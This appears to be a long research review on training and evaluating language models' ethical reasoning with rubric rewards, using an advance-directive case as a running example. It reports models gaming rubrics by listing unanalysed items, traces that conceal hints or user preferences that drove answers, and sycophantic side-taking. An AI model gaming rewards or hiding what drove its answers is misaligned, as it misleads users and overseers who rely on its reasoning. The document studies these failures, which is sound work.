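The rubrics encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, answers came to satisfy more of the first group, rising from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly less of the second, falling from 51.6% to 49.6%.

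Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should include, but they cannot list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. With training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to make more claims, but not to have a higher error rate per claim. The number of false claims seems to have grown mainly because the model made more claims overall.

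The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model, because they told the panel to rate conciseness and to mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong. The difference was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics cannot explain the smaller decline, even though they give more weight to avoiding errors, because the model had trained on the other rubrics.

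A strong training judge still reduced the harm, though it could not supply the missing criteria. In the researchers' comparison of all the training runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

### Why mentioning is cheaper than weighing

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious omission by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much of the problem comes from adding up criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with an ordinary weighted sum and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency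 care. The model never trained on the physicians' criteria.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that advice to see a doctor not be buried in the text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. They compared the weighted sum with their own method, ProRubric, which groups related criteria:

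| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice therefore lowered the reward no more than rewording might, while naming an item that the answer never discussed clearly raised it.

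The same incentive would affect moral reasoning, because a model can mention the patient's later remark in one sentence but has to make an argument that fits the case to weigh that remark against the directive.

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for considering the directive, 3 for considering the remark and 2 for explaining which is better evidence, and a model does these things in 90%, 50% and 10% of its answers. Training would favour mentioning the remark more often over explaining the evidence more often. Mentioning the remark in 90% of answers would raise the model's average score by 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points. Giving the explanation in 30% of answers, which is probably harder to learn, would raise it by only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points.

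ProRubric changes this by awarding a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. If the three criteria formed a group worth 8 points, and meeting one did not affect the chance of meeting another, the model's average would start at:

8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.36

Mentioning the remark more often would now raise the average by 0.29 points, while giving the explanation more often would raise it by 0.72, so training now favors learning to give the explanation.

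Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels all the group's points. A medical example is delaying urgent care. In the directive case, the clause could apply to an answer that treats the family's wishes as the patient's own.

With ProRubric, appropriateness was 36.8 and coverage was 35.0. The method recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, but the trained model still scored well below the untrained one. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

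Changes to other parts of the training helped much less. A version with answers 42% shorter reached only 27.1 for appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the fall. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses brought the score to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score, which is similar to how the VA's raters judge consultation records, did about as well as ProRubric, at 36.7.

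Even with grouping, the model can gain points by adding material that satisfies another group, because the groups' points are added together. After training, its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000. Very large groups can also leave a model with little to learn from, because most answers fail them. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers they compared had identical rewards. Grouping also cannot help if the judge accepts a mention of an idea as an explanation of it.

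*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the fall in appropriateness to how rewards combine criteria, while Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise what their rubrics left out. The two explanations can both be partly right. Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum matters, but missing criteria could still account for much of the rest.

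The wording of the criteria also matters. In science, many criteria required a derivation, and naming an item without analysing it did not detectably raise the score. Appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points, apparently because the model added correct material that nobody had asked for. In creative and other writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points.

The science results also show how unreliable judging without a rubric can be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. In medicine, though, both judges usually preferred the untrained model.

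### Training models on moral reasoning

These experiments mainly concern medicine and science, not ethics. Even in the medical part of *Rubrics as Rewards*, only 1.9% of the questions were about medical ethics. A medical rubric can also require a correct answer, such as a safe drug dose, but a contested moral case has no agreed answer.

Some researchers have rewarded moral reasoning directly. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small language model to follow a chosen ethical theory. They used 680 dilemmas on which people disagreed, and used another model to identify the action each theory supported. They rewarded the model both for choosing that action and for reasoning in the theory's terms. They then scored how well its choices fitted the theory, from 0 to 1. On new dilemmas, training raised this score by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics. This is good evidence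 that training can make a model follow a theory, but the score does not measure how well the model argues. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) taught moral reasons to a simulated delivery agent, rather than a language model, by correcting its behaviour in particular cases.

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models directly on the expert rubrics from MoReBench. GPT-5 would have been too expensive as the training judge, so they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its grading. The small model's decisions matched GPT-5's 87.1% of the time for the general dilemmas and 69.2% of the time for those that require a particular moral theory.

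Their reward treated bad criteria more severely than MoReBench's own score does:

reward = weighted share of good criteria met − weighted share of bad criteria met

On the invented four-criterion rubric, Chen's answer to the directive case earned 5 of the 8 points for good criteria, so its reward would be 0.625. If it also advised misleading the family, the rubric's only bad criterion, its reward would fall to −0.375. On MoReBench's scale, the same advice would lower the score only from 0.70 to 0.50. Zhang and colleagues' reward therefore makes it harder to offset terrible advice with a long list of considerations, at least when the rubric has few bad criteria.

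The most effective of five training algorithms raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 0.37 to 0.67 on the general dilemmas and from 0.43 to 0.72 on the theory dilemmas. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 0.45 to 0.72 on the general dilemmas and from 0.51 to 0.76 on the theory dilemmas. It is unclear whether GPT-5 or the small training judge gave these final scores. If the training judge did, its grading errors could account for some of the improvement. This is a particular concern for the theory dilemmas, where the training judge agreed with GPT-5 less often than Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with their panel. Zhang and colleagues also reported no comparison by ethicists who had not seen the rubrics.

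The trained models' answers became very similar. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities for a positive review of a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues compared six answers from models trained with three algorithms. All six listed the considerations, set out the pros and cons of each option, and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

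The researchers also mapped high-scoring answers by meaning and found that answers about moral dilemmas clustered more tightly than answers about mathematics problems. They concluded that good moral answers may vary less than people assume. But the rubrics or the judge could also have rewarded one template. The map is consistent with both explanations because the reward determined which answers counted as good. A template for the directive case might list everyone's interests, compare stopping with continuing, and suggest another family meeting. It could meet many criteria without addressing the disagreement between Adler and Boyd about what the patient wanted.

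*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. The Google DeepMind team trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, each argued from five ethical theories. The model wrote eight answers at a time and compared them in pairs, considering 15 aspects of argument quality. Answers that won more comparisons earned more reward. Unlike MoReBench's rubrics, this reward didn't use a list of considerations to mention.

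Before training, the researchers tested the model as a judge on pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When the order of the arguments did not change its choice, it picked the one people preferred 78.5% of the time. That figure was 93.3% when people's preference was strongest, but only 55.0% when their ratings were close. Contested cases may often produce arguments of similar quality, and on those this judge would do little better than chance.

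Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. The share of indirect answers to people seeking everyday advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The model's moral judgment did not improve on the other tests. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the share of its answers that accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Given the same conflict told from each side, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, about as often as before training.

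The experiment used one small model, trained once in each version, and no people rated its new arguments. Choosing the moral of a fable is also a narrow test of moral judgment. The results are therefore better evidence that the reward failed to improve judgment than that it made judgment worse.

The model's style clearly changed, with more uses of "must" and "should" and fewer of "because" and "though". *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that ordinary training on human or AI approval has a similar effect, because it rewards the language of moral principles whether or not a model has learned to apply them. In the directive case, a model with this style might tell the daughter that treatment must continue and the doctor that it must stop, sounding equally sure both times.

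## Whether the stated reasoning is what produced the decision

If a model gives the daughter and the doctor opposite verdicts on the same case, its arguments can't fully explain those verdicts, even if each argument is good, because only the person asking has changed.

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its answer. Faithful reasoning can still be poor, and a careful argument from the directive is unfaithful if the model would have recommended stopping to anyone who sounded like a doctor. Raters who use a rubric score only the written argument, so their scores don't show whether it is faithful. Raters of hospital consultation records have the same problem.

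### Planting a reason

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they supply one themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

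If a hint changed 40 answers and the traces acknowledged it in 10 of those cases, the rate would be 25%.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises these results and adds that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training made models use hints more often to gain reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

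Young repeated the main experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without hints, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge model, classified 69.7% of these responses as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

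DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost double its earlier rate. But Young's hints were more explicit than before, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed, so the higher score is weak evidence that traces have become more faithful.

The choice of judge also makes a large difference. Young compared Claude Sonnet 4 with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

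| Hint towards a wrong answer | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's count | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

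Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the keyword search counted any trace that mentioned the hint, for example by saying what the professor believed. In the directive case, a trace might mention that the daughter wants treatment to continue but argue only from her mother's later remark, without acknowledging that the daughter's wish had decided the answer.

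By Claude Sonnet 4's count, traces were least likely to acknowledge hints that gave an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answer, and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the pattern holds for moral advice, that is a bad sign, because people who ask for such advice often say what they already think.

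A hint experiment can also make a trace look less faithful than it is. A model that is unsure between two answers may switch to the hinted one by chance, and its trace would then score lower for faithfulness because it omits a hint that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by hinting at wrong answers to open-ended questions that the model had already answered correctly. A model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance when it has no list of options.

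### Preferences in messages and files

Moral questions often contain clues about what the user would like to hear, though they rarely come with a planted answer key. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, on such clues. Some clues concerned politics, and others indicated whether the user favoured utilitarian or duty-based ethics.

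The researchers put each clue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The clue either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. They then checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue. They combined the two rates:

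silent adoption = share of answers on the user's side × (1 − share of those whose traces record the decision)

If 50% of answers took the user's side and the traces recorded the decision in 60% of those, the other 40% would be silent adoption, or 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4).

On all 15 models, the traces recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from tools than for clues in the user's message. Instructing the models to say where their information came from narrowed that gap on seven models, but on four of those, mostly because silent adoption rose for clues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

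The absolute rates of silent adoption may be too high. Across the models, answers took the user's side in 43% to 58% of the counted cases. Each scenario appeared with clues pointing to each side, so a model that always took the same side regardless of the clues would match half of them. The researchers partly guarded against this by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position when given no clue. But a long email could make a model more decisive without moving it toward the user's side.

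Suppose a model with access to the daughter's email finds a message telling a friend that she can't bear to let her mother go. The model then recommends continuing treatment, and its trace discusses only the mother's remark. Someone who read only the trace could not tell whether the remark was enough to produce that recommendation or whether the model would have recommended something else without the email.

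### Traces and final answers

Researchers can also alter the trace itself instead of planting a hint. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the trace determines the answer, a serious mistake in it should often change the answer. The trace's influence on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

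In the directive case, a researcher could insert the false statement that the directive doesn't cover permanent unconsciousness and let the model continue. If the model still recommended stopping because "the directive applies", the inserted statement had no effect. But the model might have noticed the mistake and corrected it, so the researcher would also have to read the reasoning that followed it.

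A model can also in effect settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity that found this in some models. The resulting trace might contain a good argument for the answer, but the later steps would not have produced that answer.

The comparison of traces and answers in *MOREBENCH* is much less direct. Chiu and colleagues scored both with the expert rubrics and calculated the correlation between the two scores across 14 models. It was 0.47 (p = 0.08) with the length correction and 0.21 (p = 0.47) without it. With so few models, the 95% intervals run from about −0.08 to 0.80 and from −0.36 to 0.67, so both results are compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one.

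Even a precise correlation would be weak evidence about faithfulness, because it compares each model's average scores. A model could write thorough traces and thorough answers that rested on different reasons, and both averages would be high. Another model could reason faithfully but leave most of its reasoning out of a short answer, which would lower only its average answer score. The length correction could also create a correlation by itself, because it raises both scores of any model that writes short traces and short answers.

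For the eight models that are not open-weight, the traces also tended to be summaries. Chiu and colleagues treat these summaries as a kind of self-report and acknowledge that they are not strictly comparable with full traces.

Young's data allow a closer comparison because they show whether the same hint appears in both the thinking trace and the final answer. A keyword search found it in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, but the gap is large enough that a user who sees only the final answer will often miss an influence mentioned in the trace.

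*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looked for conflicts between models' moral arguments and their choices. Thirteen models responded to six classic dilemmas, and a judge model classified the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. Arguments and choices broadly matched, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, used the language of the highest stages to defend choices the paper considered more typical of lower ones.

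That mismatch is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons more than actions. Someone could refuse to steal a medicine out of fear of prison or out of respect for other people's rights. Assigning a stage to the choice requires guessing the reasoning behind it, which is what is in question.

### Changing the case

Researchers can test what influences a model's answers without relying on its explanation of them. They change one detail of a case and compare the answers. The judgment should change only if the detail is morally relevant.

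The table shows invented results for a model that received three versions of the directive case 100 times each:

| Version | Added detail | Recommendations to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 55 |
| Irrelevant change | The meeting room smelled of rotting food | 30 |
| Relevant change | A friend who heard the "every chance" remark says the patient was discussing a knee operation | 58 |

The friend's report makes the remark much weaker evidence about life support. Adler, who already doubted the remark, would still recommend stopping, but Boyd, who relied on it, should now reconsider. The model barely responded to the report, and its shift from 55 to 58 could be chance, but it did respond to the smell. If its traces in the second version discussed only the directive and the remark, they would be unfaithful as well, and they might still score well on a rubric.

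Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran tests much like the one with the smell. They collected 60 emotional distractors, half short stories and half images, and removed extreme ones that might excuse a person from ordinary duties. They placed the distractors before existing moral questions. In one set of questions, the model chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run.

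Unpleasant stories made the models less likely to choose the action that followed common moral rules. The study's most striking result comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose average probability of choosing that action fell by more than 30%, even in cases with a clearly preferable action. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered that model's probability too. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most slightly more than 10% in any model. Most of the 30% drop therefore seems to have come from adding an unrelated story, whether or not it was unpleasant.

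GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models tested, mostly showed no significant shift when it judged other people's behaviour. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), which tested seven models, adding positive or negative emotion to a situation reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments, and the effect was also smaller in more capable models. Some of those reversals may be defensible, since how people feel about an action can be morally relevant.

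Changes in format can also affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models show amplified human cognitive biases in moral decisions. If so, a model's answer may reflect an exaggerated human bias even when it resembles one a person would give.

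In the hit-and-run type of question, Shaw and colleagues limited the models to three tokens, or pieces of text, which left no room to reason before answering. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only slightly more stable, so reasoning might have done little to help the models set a bad smell aside.

One difficulty with these tests is that someone has to decide which details are relevant. Few people think the smell of a meeting room is a reason to continue life support, but ethicists disagree about whether the cost of a patient's care should count. A test that treated cost as irrelevant would therefore lower a model's score for taking a position that some ethicists hold. A relevant change may also leave the verdict the same, as with Adler, so researchers should measure how strongly a model favours each option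 as well as which one it picks.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, uses this kind of test to separate moral performance from moral competence. Performance requires only morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a system can "perform well but not understand".

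In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues argue that acceptable answers are weak evidence of competence because a model may have learned them from its training data. The internet contains the standard dilemmas along with centuries of commentary, so a model can imitate moral reasoning without being able to apply it to a new situation. They call this the facsimile problem and therefore want questions that models are unlikely to have seen, each with several relevant and irrelevant details that researchers can change. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie hides plans for a surprise party, while the day of the week should make no difference.

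The distinction matters most when a model faces cases that nobody has tested. If a model recommends stopping treatment because it has weighed the evidence of the patient's wishes, it should also handle an unusual directive. A model that has learned to favour directives because most published cases do could give the same answer but fail when a patient has clearly changed her mind since writing her directive.

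*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a further difficulty raised by Haas and colleagues, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of holding one stable view. This is useful if a user wants to hear what a Kantian and a utilitarian would say. But an answer that fits one perspective may not predict which perspective the model will adopt next time.

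Most published evaluations cannot show whether a model's stated reasoning produced its decision. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 10 considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. *Position* (2026) notes that the papers that assessed justifications tended to use surface checks or subjective ratings, without testing whether the reasoning supported the decision.

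Nearly all the papers also used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues, who compare most tests to pre-packaged puzzles, found only one paper that made a model extract those facts from raw information. The directive case is also pre-packaged, because its summary puts the remark next to the directive.

They also distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and they think the moral understanding of current models far exceeds their moral behaviour. If they are right, a model could explain well why a patient's wishes matter and still follow the preferences of whoever was using it.

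None of this shows that models lack competence. Lazar also wrote the more optimistic study of MoReBench with Zhu, and the two positions are compatible because an evaluation can be too weak to prove an ability and too harsh to prove its absence. Zhu and Lazar accept that the relationship between performance and competence raises deep philosophical questions, but they think recent papers have overstated the empirical evidence that models reason badly. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

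### Justification without a causal record

People may not give perfectly faithful accounts of their reasoning either. In the 1993 survey, ethics consultants' recommendations varied with what they themselves would want in a vegetative state, and few would give that as a reason in a patient's chart. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute such findings. Someone who helped a stranger near a bakery would probably say they did it because the stranger needed help. People seem to reconstruct at least some of their reasons afterwards, often sincerely.

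This is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss a model's reasoning just because it is an incomplete record of what happened inside the model. It is less reassuring when one model may advise thousands of families, because a hidden influence on that model could push all of them in the same direction. Consultants' hidden preferences vary, so they may partly cancel out across a hospital's cases.

A second reply is that a justification can be valuable even if it did not cause the decision. A mathematical proof is no worse if the mathematician had already guessed that the theorem was true. In the directive case, the daughter needs reasons she can check and challenge, which a bare verdict would not give her. If a model recommends stopping because her mother's remark concerned a knee operation, she can reply that the friend has misremembered the conversation, even if she doesn't know how the model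 arrived at its answer.

The comparison with mathematics does not hold in contested cases. A correct proof rules out the opposite conclusion, but Adler has a good argument for stopping and Boyd has a good one for continuing. A model that favoured one side for a bad reason could nearly always find a respectable argument for that side. Even if every fact in the argument were accurate, the daughter would not know that the model would have argued the other way for the doctor.

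How much this matters depends on what people do with the answer. If the family and the doctors use it to start a discussion, they can supply the missing arguments themselves, and the quality of the stated reasons may matter more than whether those reasons produced the answer. If an AI system acts on its own verdict, or a tired doctor accepts it without checking, the hidden influence determines what happens to the patient. Presenting the same facts to the model first as the doctor and then as the daughter might reveal that influence, but reading the justification more carefully would not.

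## Building and testing a reward for ethical reasoning

A developer who wants to reward ethical reasoning can learn from hospitals, which have spent decades judging advice on contested cases, and from AI researchers, who have seen what happens when models train against a score. The table compares the main methods both groups have tried.

| Method | What it scores | Who judges | Reliability | Evidence of validity |
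|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with colleagues | The recommendation | Other consultants | 93% agreement on one vignette, wide variation on six | Useful mainly in settled cases |
| Trials | Days of treatment, deaths | Researchers using hospital data | High for counting days | Does not show what the patient wanted |
| Satisfaction surveys | How useful people found the advice | Mostly staff | Few validated questionnaires | People may be rating whether they got their way |
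| ECQAT | The written record | Trained raters | 43% on four levels, 74% on pass or fail | No published link to an independent measure |
| ACES | Behaviour in a simulated meeting | Trained raters | Clear definitions, but some items need interpretation | Unknown for real consultations |
| Portfolios | Past cases | Trained raters | Pilot too small for a precise estimate | A wide spread of scores |
| HEC-C exam | Knowledge | A computer | Consistent marking | Content reflects a study of what consultants do |
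| MoReBench | Points an answer makes | A judge model | About as close to one expert as a second expert was | Separates weak essays from strong ones, but the bias test was inconclusive |
| Medical rubric rewards | Points an answer makes | A judge model | 83% to 92% agreement with stronger models | Scores rose while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model |

The most consistent measures in the table, such as ventilator days and exam marks, have the least to do with ethical reasoning. Raters find it harder to agree when they have to judge an argument.

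For *PrinciplismQA*, three clinical experts graded 480 answers to medical ethics questions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.67. An automated grader reached 0.71 against the experts' average, which *PrinciplismQA* describes as slightly better than human agreement. But the average of three experts' grades contains less random error than one expert's grades, so it is easier to match. If 0.67 is the agreement between individual experts, a fourth expert of the same quality would reach about 0.75 against the average. The automated grader was probably a little worse than another expert, but close enough to be useful.

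### Sorting cases by agreement

The directive case, including the patient's later remark about wanting "every chance", can serve as a worked example.

The developer first needs to know whether the case has an answer to check. If 40 well-informed ethicists voted privately and split 24 to 16, the case would be contested. In another version, the patient never made the remark and the family agrees with the directive. That version is settled, because nearly all the ethicists would probably recommend stopping, as 93% of respondents did for a similar vignette in the 1993 survey.

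The developer might call a case settled if at least 90% of the ethicists agree and contested if fewer than 75% do, and leave cases in between out of training. Small panels make this sorting unreliable. If 18 of 20 ethicists agree, the true level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

Large panels are expensive, so the developer could screen the cases first. Chandak and colleagues had a language model check whether both options in a draft dilemma were legally defensible, whether neither was obviously worse, and whether the conflict came from values rather than a dispute about which treatment works better. A draft that fails one of these checks may have a settled answer, or may depend on a medical question that ethicists cannot answer.

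In the settled version, an answer that recommends continuing treatment would earn nothing. An answer that recommends stopping would still need to be scored on its reasoning, because a model that always agrees with families could also reach the right conclusion. In the contested version, neither conclusion would earn points.

### Scoring the reasoning

For the contested version, the developer might use this rubric:

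| Group | What the answer must do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's wishes | Describe the directive accurately, consider the later remark, and explain from the facts which is better evidence | 4 |
| The people affected | Ask why the family objects, and identify who may legally decide | 2 |
| The conclusion | Draw a conclusion that follows from its reasons, and name a fact that would change it | 2 |

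An answer earns the points for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. It gets no points for the patient's wishes if it treats the family's wishes as the patient's, and it scores zero overall if it advises misleading the family about the prognosis.

The judge makes only yes-or-no decisions because the VA's raters agreed much more often on pass or fail than on four levels. A single pass or fail would give a model little information about how to improve, but this rubric's decisions add up to one of five possible totals. Other research supports yes-or-no decisions. *RubricsTree* (2026), a paper on AI health assistants, found that replacing broad principles with yes-or-no criteria raised agreement with medical experts (kappa) from 0.431 to 0.787. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, giving each group of criteria four levels of credit worked no better than giving all or none.

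The grouping makes it harder to earn points by listing considerations. Suppose Adler and Boyd both write answers that meet all seven criteria, while Chen again overlooks the remark. A fourth answer mentions everything but weighs nothing:

| Answer | Criteria met (out of 7) | Points (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Adler's | 7 | 8 |
| Boyd's | 7 | 8 |
| Chen's | 5 | 4 |
| The list | 4 | 2 |

The list would earn 57% of the points if every criterion counted equally, but it earns 25% with grouping. Chen still gets half the points, which some ethicists would think too generous. The developer could withhold all points from answers that fail the first group, but then a model that nearly always failed that group would have little to learn from.

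A judge could still mistake a confident sentence for an explanation, so the developer should also change the facts to test whether the model weighs the remark, for example by adding the friend's report about the knee operation. The model would answer the two versions separately, and both answers would earn a bonus if a judge found that the second gave the remark less weight. Merely mentioning the remark would not earn the bonus, but Adler and Boyd could each earn it without changing their conclusions.

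People who have faced such decisions should help write the criteria. Yoon and colleagues cite 20 studies that used input from healthcare professionals to assess ethics consultations, but only eight that used feedback from patients or families. Shan and Shao recommend involving a range of stakeholders in writing rubrics for AI and creating a formal way to contest and revise those rubrics. Former surrogates and people who have signed directives would not vote on whether to stop treatment, but they might notice something the ethicists missed, such as whether the advice gives relatives time to say goodbye.

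Finally, the developer should set a fixed word limit. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues penalised answers that were longer than the others in the same group, but their model's answers still grew from 780 words to 1,078. A relative penalty has no effect when all the answers in a group get longer. A word limit would not prevent other kinds of reward hacking, since shorter answers barely helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

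### Training the judges

Judges need practice on answers that experts have already scored. This calibration set might contain 300 answers, half for writing instructions and examples and half held back for testing. The answers should include planted errors, such as a false description of the directive.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, provides some evidence that written instructions improve agreement between judges. Two models from different families graded the severity of 683 test items using definitions, worked examples and a four-step procedure, and reached a kappa of 0.662. Without the instructions, two models from the same family reached only 0.177, even though they agreed 66% of the time. The pairs of models were different, so the instructions may not explain the whole improvement. As the title suggests, judges may also miss what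 an answer leaves out, so the calibration set should contain many answers like Chen's.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most in training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges with a panel of stronger models on medical answers. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel withheld in 10.3% of decisions and withheld credit that the panel gave in 6.8%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 37.1% and 1.0%. A model trained with undeserved credit learns to repeat whatever earned it, so the developer should measure this error separately and choose a judge that rarely makes it.

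The judge should also be separate from the model being trained. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the same model for both roles, and training made it a less consistent judge. The share of argument pairs on which it reached no stable preference rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

If the developer does update the judge, Shan and Shao suggest having it score a fixed set of answers again and calculating:

drift = 1 − correlation between the new scores and the original ones

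A correlation of 0.85 would give a drift of 0.15. This check can detect a change in the judge, but even an unchanged judge can make more mistakes as the model learns to write answers unlike those in the calibration set. Experts should therefore score some of the model's latest answers throughout training.

### Five tests in order

The developer should set pass marks before seeing any results. These are only illustrative, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

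| Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| 1. Agreement between judges | Kappa of at least 0.60 for each group of criteria, with undeserved credit in at most 5% of decisions |
| 2. Weak, middling and strong reasoning | The better answer scores higher in at least 75% of pairs, counting a tie as half |
| 3. Equally good opposite conclusions | The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 |
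| 4. Irrelevant changes | Rewording moves the average score by at most 0.02, and an irrelevant fact moves the share of answers recommending each option by less than 5 percentage points |
| 5. Outside judges who do not see the rubric | They prefer the trained model's answers in at least 60% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50% |

The order matters because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. If judges cannot agree on scores, a small difference between Adler's average and Boyd's could be noise. A failed test should lead to repairs, and passing should not count as proof of quality. Magnus thought the portfolio pilot's organisers were perhaps mistaken to define who had passed, because the work was preliminary.

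**Agreement between judges.** At least two ethicists and the judge model should score the same answers independently. If 60% of answers pass, a kappa of 0.60 requires about 81% raw agreement, more than the VA's raters achieved. If the ethicists still disagree about a criterion after discussing it, the developer should rewrite it so that answers from either moral view can satisfy it.

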